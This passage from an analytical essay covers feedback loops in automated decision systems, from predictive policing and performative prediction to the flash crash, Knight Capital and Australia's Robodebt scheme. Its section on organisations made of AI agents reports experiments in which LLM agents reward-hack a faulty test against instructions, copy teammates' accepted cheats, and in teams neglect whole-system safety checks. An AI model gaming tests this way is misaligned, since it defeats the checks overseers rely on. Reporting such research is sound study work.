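Allocating patrols in proportion to recorded crime preserves the original gap between A and B. A gets 55% of the patrols, and they find 55% of the new crimes, which seems to confirm that the allocation was right. If every patrol goes to A, its share of the records climbs towards 100%, and B's total never changes because no patrols are there to record crimes.

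Chance also affects A's long-run share, which in the one-officer model is a random draw from a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends only on the starting records. With 55 and 45 records, the share will probably settle between 45% and 65%. With only 11 and 9, it could easily settle anywhere from a third to three-quarters. More data don't move the share back towards the correct 50%, because the early records determine where the later ones come from.

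A small real difference in crime between the districts eventually distorts patrols more. Suppose a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. Ensign and colleagues take the goal to be patrols in proportion to crime, which would give B about 52% of visits. But they prove that allocating patrols in proportion to recorded crime will eventually send them all to B. If visits start out equal, B produces about 52% of the new records, so it gets more visits and then a still larger share of the next records, and its share keeps rising toward 100%.

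The drift can be very slow, though. If each district starts with 50 records, B's share will typically reach 60% after about 7,000 new records and two-thirds only after about 150,000. The drift is faster when a system discards old records, because each new one then counts for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with the Oakland data, discarding 1% of old records each round. Over 1,000 days, the patrols converged on the busier of two areas, which should have received 56.7% of them.

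They correct for this by discarding some of the records. If 55% of patrols go to A, the police ignore 55% of the crimes patrols find in A and 45% of those they find in B. In the example with equal crime, the day's 5.5 discoveries in A and 4.5 in B both shrink to 2.475, so the new data correctly show no difference. Dividing each district's discoveries by its number of patrols has the same effect. In the Oakland simulations, the corrected urn settled near the true rates. The method can't help when every patrol goes to A, because B then has no discoveries to adjust.

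Most crime records, however, come partly from residents, who can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports weaken the loop without ending it. Suppose reports and patrol discoveries carry equal weight, and residents report crime at its true rate. By their formula, the districts with rates of 10% and 11% then settle with 53.6% of patrols in B instead of 100%. That is only about one percentage point more than B's share of crime. But residents' reports may not reflect the true rate, because people may distrust the police in one district and call them readily in another.

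### Forecasts that come true

Patrols can change the record of crime even if the amount of crime stays the same. Predictions can also change the outcome itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

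In their framework the data depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that appears once the organisation uses that model. Retraining means choosing the parameters with the lowest average loss, or penalty for error, on the data that the previous model produced:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises average loss on D(θ(t))

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on its own data gives the same model back.

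The simplest case is a forecast of one number. Suppose 10% of a bank's customers would default if the bank expected no defaults and set its interest rates accordingly. Each percentage point in the forecast raises interest rates enough to add half a point to defaults. The bank uses each year's default rate as its forecast for the next year, so

θ(t+1) = a + εθ(t), with a = 10 and ε = 0.5.

If θ(0) = 0, the next forecasts are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, approaching 20. The error halves every year, from 10 points to 5 to 2.5. Eventually the bank forecasts that 20% of customers will default, and 20% do. An auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes would find nothing wrong, although the forecasts have doubled the default rate.

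The stable point is a / (1 − ε), so a stronger effect leads to a higher default rate even when retraining converges. With ε = 0.8 the default rate settles at 50%. With ε = 1 it rises by ten points a year and never settles. With ε = 1.2 the forecasts are 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7, 74.4 and 99.3, so within six years the bank expects almost everyone to default.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this condition, in which retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β and may never settle otherwise. Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1, as in the bank's case.

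A modeller could try to anticipate these effects and choose the model with the lowest loss on the data it will itself produce. Perdomo and colleagues call this model performatively optimal, but it is optimal only for prediction. One of their examples is a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. With numbers added, it could describe two groups of students whose chances of passing a course would be 70% and 30% without any forecast. Each point by which a forecast differs from 50% moves the real chance another 0.2 points in the same direction. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, which turn out to be correct. The optimal model predicts about 83% and 17%, and the real chances become about 77% and 23%. Its forecasts are too extreme, but its loss is lower because it pushes the real chances further from 50%, which makes the results easier to predict. A school that chose the model with the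 lowest loss would therefore choose the one that widens the gap more.

These convergence results assume that small changes in a model cause small changes in the data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that this often fails when organisations act on a cut-off. Suppose an agency inspects a type of claim only if it forecasts a lot of fraud, and inspections deter nearly all of it. A high forecast leads to inspections and little fraud, so the next forecast is low. The inspections stop, fraud returns, and retraining alternates between the two forecasts indefinitely. (Delay can also cause swings like these.)

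Acting on a prediction can make it look wrong or make it come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors treat the patients at risk, so their blood pressure does not fall and the warnings look like false alarms. A model retrained on those records could give the next such patient a misleadingly low risk score. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can remain accurate while doing harm, for example if doctors withhold treatment from patients with poor predicted survival. Because a fall in accuracy may also be a sign that the model is helping, accuracy alone is a poor way to detect harm in a closed loop.

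### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bank that charges too much interest still finds out whether the borrower repays, but a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the outcome that a model learns to predict. The researchers who tested the bail algorithm had the same problem, because they could not observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

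In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a lender publishes a model, people apply, the model scores them, and the lender sees outcomes only for those who score above a threshold. The simplest response is to retrain on the accepted applicants alone, which the paper calls naive.

A lender's mistaken refusals tend to last longer than its mistaken approvals, because it gets repayment data only on the applicants it approves. Suppose 10% of self-employed applicants would default, but 3 of a lender's first 10 self-employed customers do. The chance of luck at least that bad is about 7%, so a lender that sorts its customers into a hundred groups like this should expect it in about seven of them. The model now estimates the risk at 30%, and the lender refuses all self-employed applicants, so it gets no new data to show that the estimate is too high. If none of the first 10 had defaulted,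 the lender would have kept lending, and later defaults would have corrected the model's low estimate.

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) similarly finds that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong characteristics of fraud. The model rates unfamiliar types of fraud as low-risk, so nobody investigates them and the model gets no confirmed examples to learn from.

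### When the record measures the wrong thing

Even complete records can mislead if they measure the wrong thing. A proxy target is a measurable quantity that stands in for what an organisation wants to know. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), a British study, lists arrests as a poor proxy for offending and identifies this as a cause of feedback loops.

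The invented benefits agency treats repayment as evidence of overpayment. When it lowered its threshold, it flagged another 3,000 claimants, of whom 400 had been overpaid. Suppose all 400 repay, and so do half of the other 2,600, out of fear or confusion. The software records 1,700 correct flags, a success rate of 57%, but the true rate is 13%. It then retrains on those records and gets better at finding people who are likely to pay when they receive a letter, whether or not they were overpaid.

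This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Repayments may have been a reasonable sign of overpayment before the agency used them to train its software. Optimising for repayments weakens that connection, because the software can increase them in ways other than finding overpayments.

In a less extreme, documented case, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to find possible fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first benefit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), an assessment of the model's fairness, counts a referral as correct if an official then refuses the payment. But an official might refuse an honest claimant who cannot find the right document, or pay a skilled fraudster. According to DWP's entry in the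 public register of algorithmic tools, the model's training target comes from the outcomes of past advances, so these mistakes could also enter the next version.

The assessment, which covered April 2024 to March 2025, found that the model flagged some age groups more often than claimants aged 35 to 44, but officials refused a smaller share of those referrals. *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, identifies these groups as claimants aged 45 and over. They were more likely to have to find and provide extra evidence. The model also flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but officials refused flagged claims from both groups at about the same rate. That result is harder to interpret, since it could also mean there was more fraud to find among non-UK nationals. DWP decided to retrain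 the model and keep using it.

DWP's arrangement also protects against feedback in two ways. Officials review a random control group alongside the model's referrals, and they don't know which is which, so they can't refuse a claimant merely because the model flagged the claim. By this comparison, the model was about three times as effective as random selection. However, the comparison counts every refusal as fraud. DWP has told a parliamentary committee that it has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure exactly how many advance requests are fraudulent.

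### How strong the loops are in practice

DWP's figures come from a system in live use, but they cover only one year and don't show whether the mismatch grew between versions of the model. Few studies have followed a deployed system long enough to show this, so much of the evidence on feedback still comes from simulations. Recent simulations have produced less alarming results than the early models, but the results are also less clear-cut.

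*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used real crime records from Baltimore to compare PredPol's algorithm with ordinary hot-spot policing, which maps where past crimes cluster. It simulated 300 days of patrols 20 times in each of eight settings, which differed in the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported it. Patrols became more concentrated under both methods. PredPol's algorithm was the most accurate in seven of the eight settings and gave the smallest average racial gap in police presence in five. In some cases the loop sent more police to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result.

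These findings weaken the claim that predictive software is the main cause of the problem, since a police force with a simple map can create the same feedback loop, but they don't show that the software is safe. Semsar and colleagues warn that bias grew faster under predictive policing overall, so a longer simulation might reverse the ranking. But measured by the gap in police presence, hot-spot maps based on a single month of records drifted fastest in most settings.

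*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) provides the best evidence from real patrols. It studied an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. The PredPol software marked the 24 riskiest squares in each district for every shift, and officers visited them between calls. In November 2019 the police added burglaries to the crimes behind the predictions, which changed the squares on the officers' maps. The software kept calculating the old squares in the background, so Jabri could compare squares that officers saw with similar ones they would have seen without the change.

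Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 marked squares, and there was weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose. Patrols can therefore either lower or raise the number of records. They lower it when they deter crimes such as robbery, and the square should then gradually drop down the list. They raise it when they mainly notice offences that would otherwise go unrecorded, such as traffic offences. This jurisdiction based its predictions on crimes like robbery, assault and vehicle theft, so its feedback loop probably limited itself. Racial disparities in arrests still widened, so a loop without runaway feedback is not necessarily fair.

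PredPol's defenders often cite an earlier trial in Los Angeles. In a study published in 2018, the company's founders compared days when the algorithm chose the patrol areas with days when human analysts did. According to the abstract, the proportion of arrests by racial or ethnic group did not differ significantly. This suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, who may have worked from the same biased records. Semsar and colleagues note that the trial did not examine how patrols become concentrated after long use.

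Sometimes the loop never closes because no one acts on the system's predictions. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) found that fewer than 1% of the predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, matched a reported crime. Officials there said they had never used the predictions to direct patrols. If so, the software could not have distorted the town's records, though the town was paying for predictions it did not use.

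Together, these studies suggest that runaway feedback is most likely when officials discover most of the data themselves, have a lot of discretion over what to record, and follow the software. Drug possession and traffic offences fit this description better than burglary. Benefit fraud fits it fairly well, because nobody reports it the way a householder reports a break-in.

### How to repair the data

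An organisation can start by examining some cases at random, which engineers call exploration. The police could send ten of every hundred patrols to randomly chosen districts. A lender could approve a few applicants its model would refuse. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* gives the example of an insurer that receives ten car accident claims in a day and can investigate only one. The insurer could pick the claim by a lottery in which each claim's chance is proportional to its predicted risk, instead of always picking the most suspicious one.

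Exploration need not lower performance much. *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulated debt-collection business for testing decision methods, compared a system that never explored with one that made 8% of its choices at random. The random choices lowered the system's score by about 0.5%. This was a modelled score, not actual cash, and the real harm from exploration also depends on who bears it. A random loan that goes wrong costs the bank money and may leave the borrower in debt, while a random fraud check delays payment to someone who is probably honest.

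Reweighting lets an organisation learn more from cases it has already seen. If a lender approves one in ten applicants from a group by lottery, each approved applicant can stand for ten. This fails if the lender approves nobody from the group, because there are no outcomes to reweight. It can also fail when people use information that is missing from the data. A judge may release the calmer of two defendants whose files look identical, so the released defendant is a poor guide to the one in jail. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that in this situation the data may support only a range of answers. A single answer requires that every type of case has some chance of selection and that the choice doesn't depend on reasons missing from the data.

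Data from outside the loop avoid some of these problems. The health survey in the Oakland study was useful because its answers didn't depend on where the police had been. An agency could collect similar data through random audits. But outside data have their own biases. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá, using only crimes that victims reported. According to Semsar and colleagues, the models predicted fewer hot spots wherever victims reported less, regardless of how much crime there was. The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), a record of an American workshop, notes that the choice between calls for service and arrests changes what the software predicts.

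None of these methods can correct a bad proxy, because even a perfectly random sample of repayments measures only repayments. Someone has to ask what each entry in the record means, and a person who approves individual cases is badly placed to do so. An officer sent to district A will find crime there, and an official who opens a flagged claim will sometimes find fraud. Each result makes the system look right, and neither person sees the cases it passed over.

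In DWP's assessment, analysts noticed the problem with older claimants only because they compared groups across a whole year. Even with this wider check, if DWP retrains the model on past refusals, the new version will match those refusals more closely, but the refusals will be no better as a measure of fraud. To test that measure, investigators would have to reopen a random selection of refused and paid requests and find out which claimants had been honest.

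## How speed, delay and scale outrun correction

It takes weeks to reopen old claims and find out which claimants were honest, and the software keeps deciding new claims in the meantime. Even an accurate measurement can arrive too late to be useful. Delay can make a loop's corrections overshoot, and it lets wrong decisions pile up until somebody notices them.

### Correcting from old figures

Suppose the benefits agency wants 500 claims waiting at any time, enough to keep its staff busy without keeping claimants waiting long. It has 600. Every week, scheduling software changes staff hours so as to remove k times the excess. If x(t) is the excess in week t and new claims arrive at a steady rate, then

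x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t) = (1 − k)·x(t)

The excess shrinks toward zero if 1 − k is between −1 and 1, so the loop is stable for any k between 0 and 2. With k = 1.2, the software overcorrects by a fifth each time, but the excess still shrinks, from 100 to −20, then 4, then −0.8.

Now suppose the figures take a week to compile, so that each correction responds to the previous week's excess:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

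This loop is stable only for k between 0 and 1. With k = 1.2, and an excess of 100 in the week before the start as well, the two versions of the office diverge quickly:

| Week | Backlog with current figures | Backlog with week-old figures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 1 | 480 | 480 |
| 2 | 504 | 360 |
| 3 | 499 | 384 |
| 5 | 500 | 691 |
| 8 | 500 | 245 |
| 11 | 500 | 833 |

In week 1 the backlog is already below the target, but the latest figure is still 600, so the software removes another 120 claims. By the time the figures show a shortage of work, the software has cut the backlog to 360, and it then overcorrects in the other direction. Each swing is about a third larger than the one before, although the software follows its rule exactly and every figure is correct for the week it describes.

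The limit of 1 comes from looking for solutions of the form x(t) = λᵗ, which requires λ² − λ + k = 0. When k is above a quarter, the solutions oscillate and the size of the swings is multiplied by √k each week, so they shrink if k is below 1 and grow if it is above. Swings can still start in a real office, but they can't grow forever because the office can't add or remove staff without limit.

Longer delays require weaker corrections. The upper limit on k falls to about 0.62 with figures two weeks old and 0.45 with figures three weeks old. The limit depends on how many corrections the office makes before it sees the effect of the first. A committee that meets monthly and reads month-old figures is one step behind, while software that acts daily on the same figures is thirty steps behind and would have to remove less than about 5% of the measured excess each day to stay stable. Automating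 the decision without speeding up the measurement can therefore make a stable process unstable.

Smaller or less frequent corrections would solve the problem. If the office with week-old figures corrected only every second week, each correction would be based on an up-to-date number, and the backlog would go to 480, then 504, then 499.

### Counting wrong decisions before detection

A rough measure of exposure is the number of decisions a day, times the error rate, times the days until someone detects the error. A system that makes 10,000 decisions a day with 2% of them wrong, and runs for 30 days before anyone notices, makes

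10,000 × 2% × 30 = 6,000 wrong decisions.

Halving the error rate would reduce the total to 3,000. Detecting the problem in three days instead would reduce it to 600. With only an annual audit as a check, it could reach 73,000.

The formula alone is no reason to prefer people to software. Five hundred officers who each decided 20 cases a day and got 4% wrong would make 12,000 mistakes in the same month. But their mistakes would have many causes, while the software's may all come from one fault that affects the same kind of claimant every time. A single fault is easier to repair once someone finds it. Until then, an affected claimant who reapplies will get the same wrong answer, whereas a different officer might get it right.

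Detecting a fault takes time even when people are looking for it. If investigators thoroughly checked 50 random decisions a day, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one mistake on the first day. But finding one mistake doesn't show that the system is faulty if the agency expects some mistakes anyway. To have a good chance of telling a 2% error rate from a normal 1%, investigators would need roughly 800 checks, which would take 16 days. The system will have made 3,200 wrong decisions by then, and it will make more while managers decide whether to stop it. Some automated errors in welfare systems continued for years.

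Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that once AI makes decisions and carries them out without approval, supervisors can't manage risk well by looking back at what a firm did. They examined the EU's AI Act and British rules on online content, data protection and financial services, all of which rely on regulated firms to identify risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failures and correct them. An agent's behaviour may also drift as it is used, and knowledge of its weaknesses is scattered among the companies that built, adapted and deployed it. Reed and colleagues want regulation to become active instead of reactive. Their argument is legal, and they don't measure how late supervisors usually are. A regulator could begin to fill that gap by asking each firm how many decisions its system would make before anyone noticed a fault.

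### The flash crash

Financial markets show what delay does when machines act within seconds. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed the events in joint findings published that September, now collected in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

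At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon sold them again, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200.

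This reselling raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster. Its designers had used volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb, but that afternoon volume was rising because buyers were scarce. The algorithm finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours. The crash didn't require any program to malfunction. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues analysed the records of individual transactions and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell.

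At 2:45:28 the exchange's software detected that further orders could push the price down too far and paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. CME Group, which runs the exchange, reported that trading resumed at about 1,056.50 and the price rose to 1,097 over the next three minutes, a gain of almost 4%. According to the joint findings, selling pressure eased during the pause and buyers came back.

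Trading in individual shares went worse, partly because of other automatic stops. Many firms had programmed their systems to pause after sharp price moves so that staff could assess the situation. Each pause protected the firm but removed a potential buyer while other sellers carried on. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from the securities' values shortly before. Some shares had sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The five-second pause worked better because it stopped buyers and sellers together.

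The staff's account attributes much of the crash to one large sale, but people still dispute the causes. American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, who pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, some of them on the day of the crash. His case casts more doubt on who started the fall than on how feedback made it worse.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

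Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American-listed shares, lost control of its software on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes a failure that began years earlier. Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones to send to the market. An old function in the router relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether the old function still worked.

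In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work. The new code reused the signal that had once activated the old function, so when the market opened, the eighth server started sending orders with no counter to stop it. Knight had accidentally turned a closed loop into an open one, so although another part of its system recorded that the orders were complete, the router never received that information.

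In 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares. Knight ended up with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion in shares bought and about $3.15 billion in shares sold. Closing them cost it more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error, but the firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's $2 million limit or give automatic warnings, and it lagged when trading was heavy. At that morning's average pace, the router would have passed the limit in less than a second, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop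 an order.

While the router was still running, technicians tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too, and the errors multiplied. Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff had enough time to switch the router off during the 45 minutes, but they spent it looking for the cause.

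Knight's outer loop had missed an earlier warning. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally traded on test data, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. It later paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

### Automatic stops

Both cases support having a machine make the first stop and a person decide what to do next. Market circuit breakers work this way. When prices move beyond a limit, the exchange automatically halts trading for a fixed time. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton, in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, called for "deep breath mechanisms" that would give markets time to restore order.

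CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the rule that the SEC approved in June 2010, which required every American market to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. A five-second pause, like the E-mini's, is long enough for new orders to arrive, but hardly long enough for a person to learn why prices are falling. The regulators' advisory committee thought that the E-mini's pause had worked well but could be too short if major news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

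Longer halts, covering the whole market, had their main test in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. On four days, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stopped all trading in American shares for 15 minutes. A review by the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to calm the market without causing harm. These effects can't be confirmed directly, because nobody can observe the same days without a halt. China had a worse experience in January 2016, when its new circuit breakers closed the market early on two of their first four days. The regulator suspended them after critics argued that investors were rushing to sell before the next halt.

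An office could use the same device more easily than a market can, because claimants don't rush to act before a halt in payment cuts. The benefits agency might stop all automatic cuts if the software ordered twice the usual number in a day. It would need to halt only the cuts, so that claimants keep their money while officers investigate, because halting the whole payment system would leave 100,000 people without income. A limit on volume would also miss a fault that harmed a steady 2% of claimants every day, since the software would never exceed its usual number of cuts. The agency would still need random checks to find such faults.

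### Organisations made of AI agents

In the market cases, simple programs interacted through prices and orders. AI agents can also read each other's work and divide a job among themselves, which gives mistakes new ways to spread. Two experiments from November 2026 measured this spread.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether agents copy each other's cheating. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the fault.

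When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. But a third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

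Late correction worked poorly. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in the record, however, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw it cheated. The effect of warnings from an honest teammate depended heavily on timing. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label yet, while 82% copied one that the record had already marked as accepted.

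Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Some of this may not be imitation, because in a separate experiment merely seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%. The habit also didn't always last, as all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on a second problem.

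The results also varied by model. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model. The one Anthropic model tested, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so an institution couldn't safely rely on a general ranking of models.

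Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied a less obvious failure, in which every agent does its own part and nobody checks the whole. They asked either one agent or a team to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The team had a manager who divided the work and eight programmers who each wrote one part. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Treating only the 27 patients needed to reach 95% in a test group of 100 would bring the average to $1,445.

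With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's software detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. A more capable model didn't always mean a larger gap. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and between 12 and 17 points for the other models.

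Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others in the group. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete system, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. That figure is weaker evidence than the gap itself, because another AI model labelled the behaviours after being told how each run had ended, and on the news task the link was clear for only one model.

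The remedies are better evidence, since the researchers could add each one and measure the result. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one programmer responsible for the whole system and able to change any part of it.

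### How far the experiments apply to institutions

Both experiments used tasks that no honest answer could fully solve, because a test was faulty or the goals conflicted. This makes cheating and neglect easier to observe and probably more common than in everyday work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models and treated the single agent's choice as the standard, although a hospital might want a different balance between missed cases and cost. The percentages therefore can't predict how often agents in a benefits office would go wrong.

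The failures arose from ordinary office conditions: targets that staff can't meet honestly, and records of past decisions for others to follow. Suppose an agent must confirm a claimant's address before closing a case, but the software checks only that the address field isn't empty. If one agent enters a placeholder and the system marks the case complete, other agents may treat that case as an approved example. The agency could test for this by giving a team of agents old claims with a few such traps before letting it decide live ones. It should test the whole team because, as the sepsis result suggests, a model that does well alone may do much worse when run as nine agents.

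Human organisations have similar problems. Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea of diffusion of responsibility from research on bystanders in emergencies and on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Agents differ in that they act faster, and an organisation may run hundreds of copies of one model, all with the same weakness.

### The cost of waiting for a person

Slowing decisions down can also do harm. If officers had to approve all 10,000 of the system's daily decisions and spent 15 minutes on each, the agency would need 333 officers working seven and a half hours a day. With 250 officers, it could approve 7,500 decisions a day, and after 30 days 75,000 claims would be waiting. A new claimant would then wait ten working days for an answer. Approval might have prevented many of the 6,000 wrong decisions, but it would have delayed a much larger number, and for someone with no other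 income a late payment can do the same damage as a refusal.

Some real delays are far longer. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2020 that about 110,000 people had died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on their disability benefit appeals. Most of those deaths were probably unrelated to the wait, since the applicants were often seriously ill, but any who were entitled to the money never received it. Slow human processes also rely on old figures, so a committee that meets quarterly can overcorrect just as software can, and software with reliable daily figures may be steadier.

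Other decisions can't wait for a person. A bank has a second or two to accept or refuse a card payment, and a thief who receives an instant transfer can move the money on within minutes. A review the next morning would usually come too late. The bank has to let software act first, but it can choose an action that a person can later correct. Since October 2024, British rules have allowed banks to delay a payment by up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The software can hold the payment at once, and an employee can call the customer before the bank decides whether to send it. If the suspicion was wrong, the delay could still make the customer late with rent or cause them to lose a house purchase.

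## Welfare systems that acted on wrong decisions before anyone checked them

Welfare agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands demanded money from claimants or stopped paying them, then left them to prove that the agency was wrong. A bank that holds a suspicious payment, by contrast, can call the customer before it makes a final decision. Inquiries and court cases have established what each welfare system measured, what rule it applied and who could have stopped it.

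### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. The debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, instead used the annual income that employers reported to the tax office. Software compared this income with what the person had declared to the benefits agency. If the two amounts differed, the person received a letter asking for an explanation. When people didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that were sometimes years old, the software spread the income evenly over the period the employer had reported, often the whole year, and used the resulting averages to calculate a debt.

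Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work and nothing in the other 13, when they claim benefit and truthfully declare no income.

| | Real income per fortnight | Declared income | Income after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | No claim | A$1,000 |
| 13 fortnights on benefit | A$0 | A$0 | A$1,000 |

The annual total is still correct, but averaging makes it falsely appear that the person left A$13,000 of income undeclared. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified version of the real rules), the person appears to owe A$450 for each fortnight on benefit, or A$5,850 in all. Averaging can also hide a real overpayment, because someone who earned the whole A$26,000 while on benefit and declared only half of it would have declared exactly the average.

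Before Robodebt, officers investigated such discrepancies themselves and could ask an employer for the actual fortnightly pay. They made roughly 20,000 of these checks a year, whereas by late 2016 the agency was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

Terry Carney, a law professor, ruled against debts calculated from average income in 2017 as a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) explains that Robodebt was unlawful because it used average income where the law required actual income, made claimants disprove their debts, and had no real evidence that the debts existed. The government already held data showing that many claimants' incomes were not steady.

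The government had received several warnings. Lawyers in the social services department advised in late 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. An outside firm reached a similar view in August 2018, but its advice stayed in draft. When Carney and other tribunal members ruled against averaging, the agency didn't appeal or change the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so most other people with averaged debts never learned of the rulings.

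The government conceded a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA, the government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero all debts that relied on averaging, and the prime minister apologised. Carney, drawing on the Royal Commission's report, counts 794,000 false debts raised against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off A$1.75 billion, and a further settlement in 2025 brought the total to A$2.4 billion.

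The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by a former chief justice of Queensland, made 57 recommendations. Several would repair the outer loop of human oversight. The commission recommended that the social services department finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why it had not, that the tribunal publish important decisions, and that the department make sure its head heard about them.

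### MiDAS

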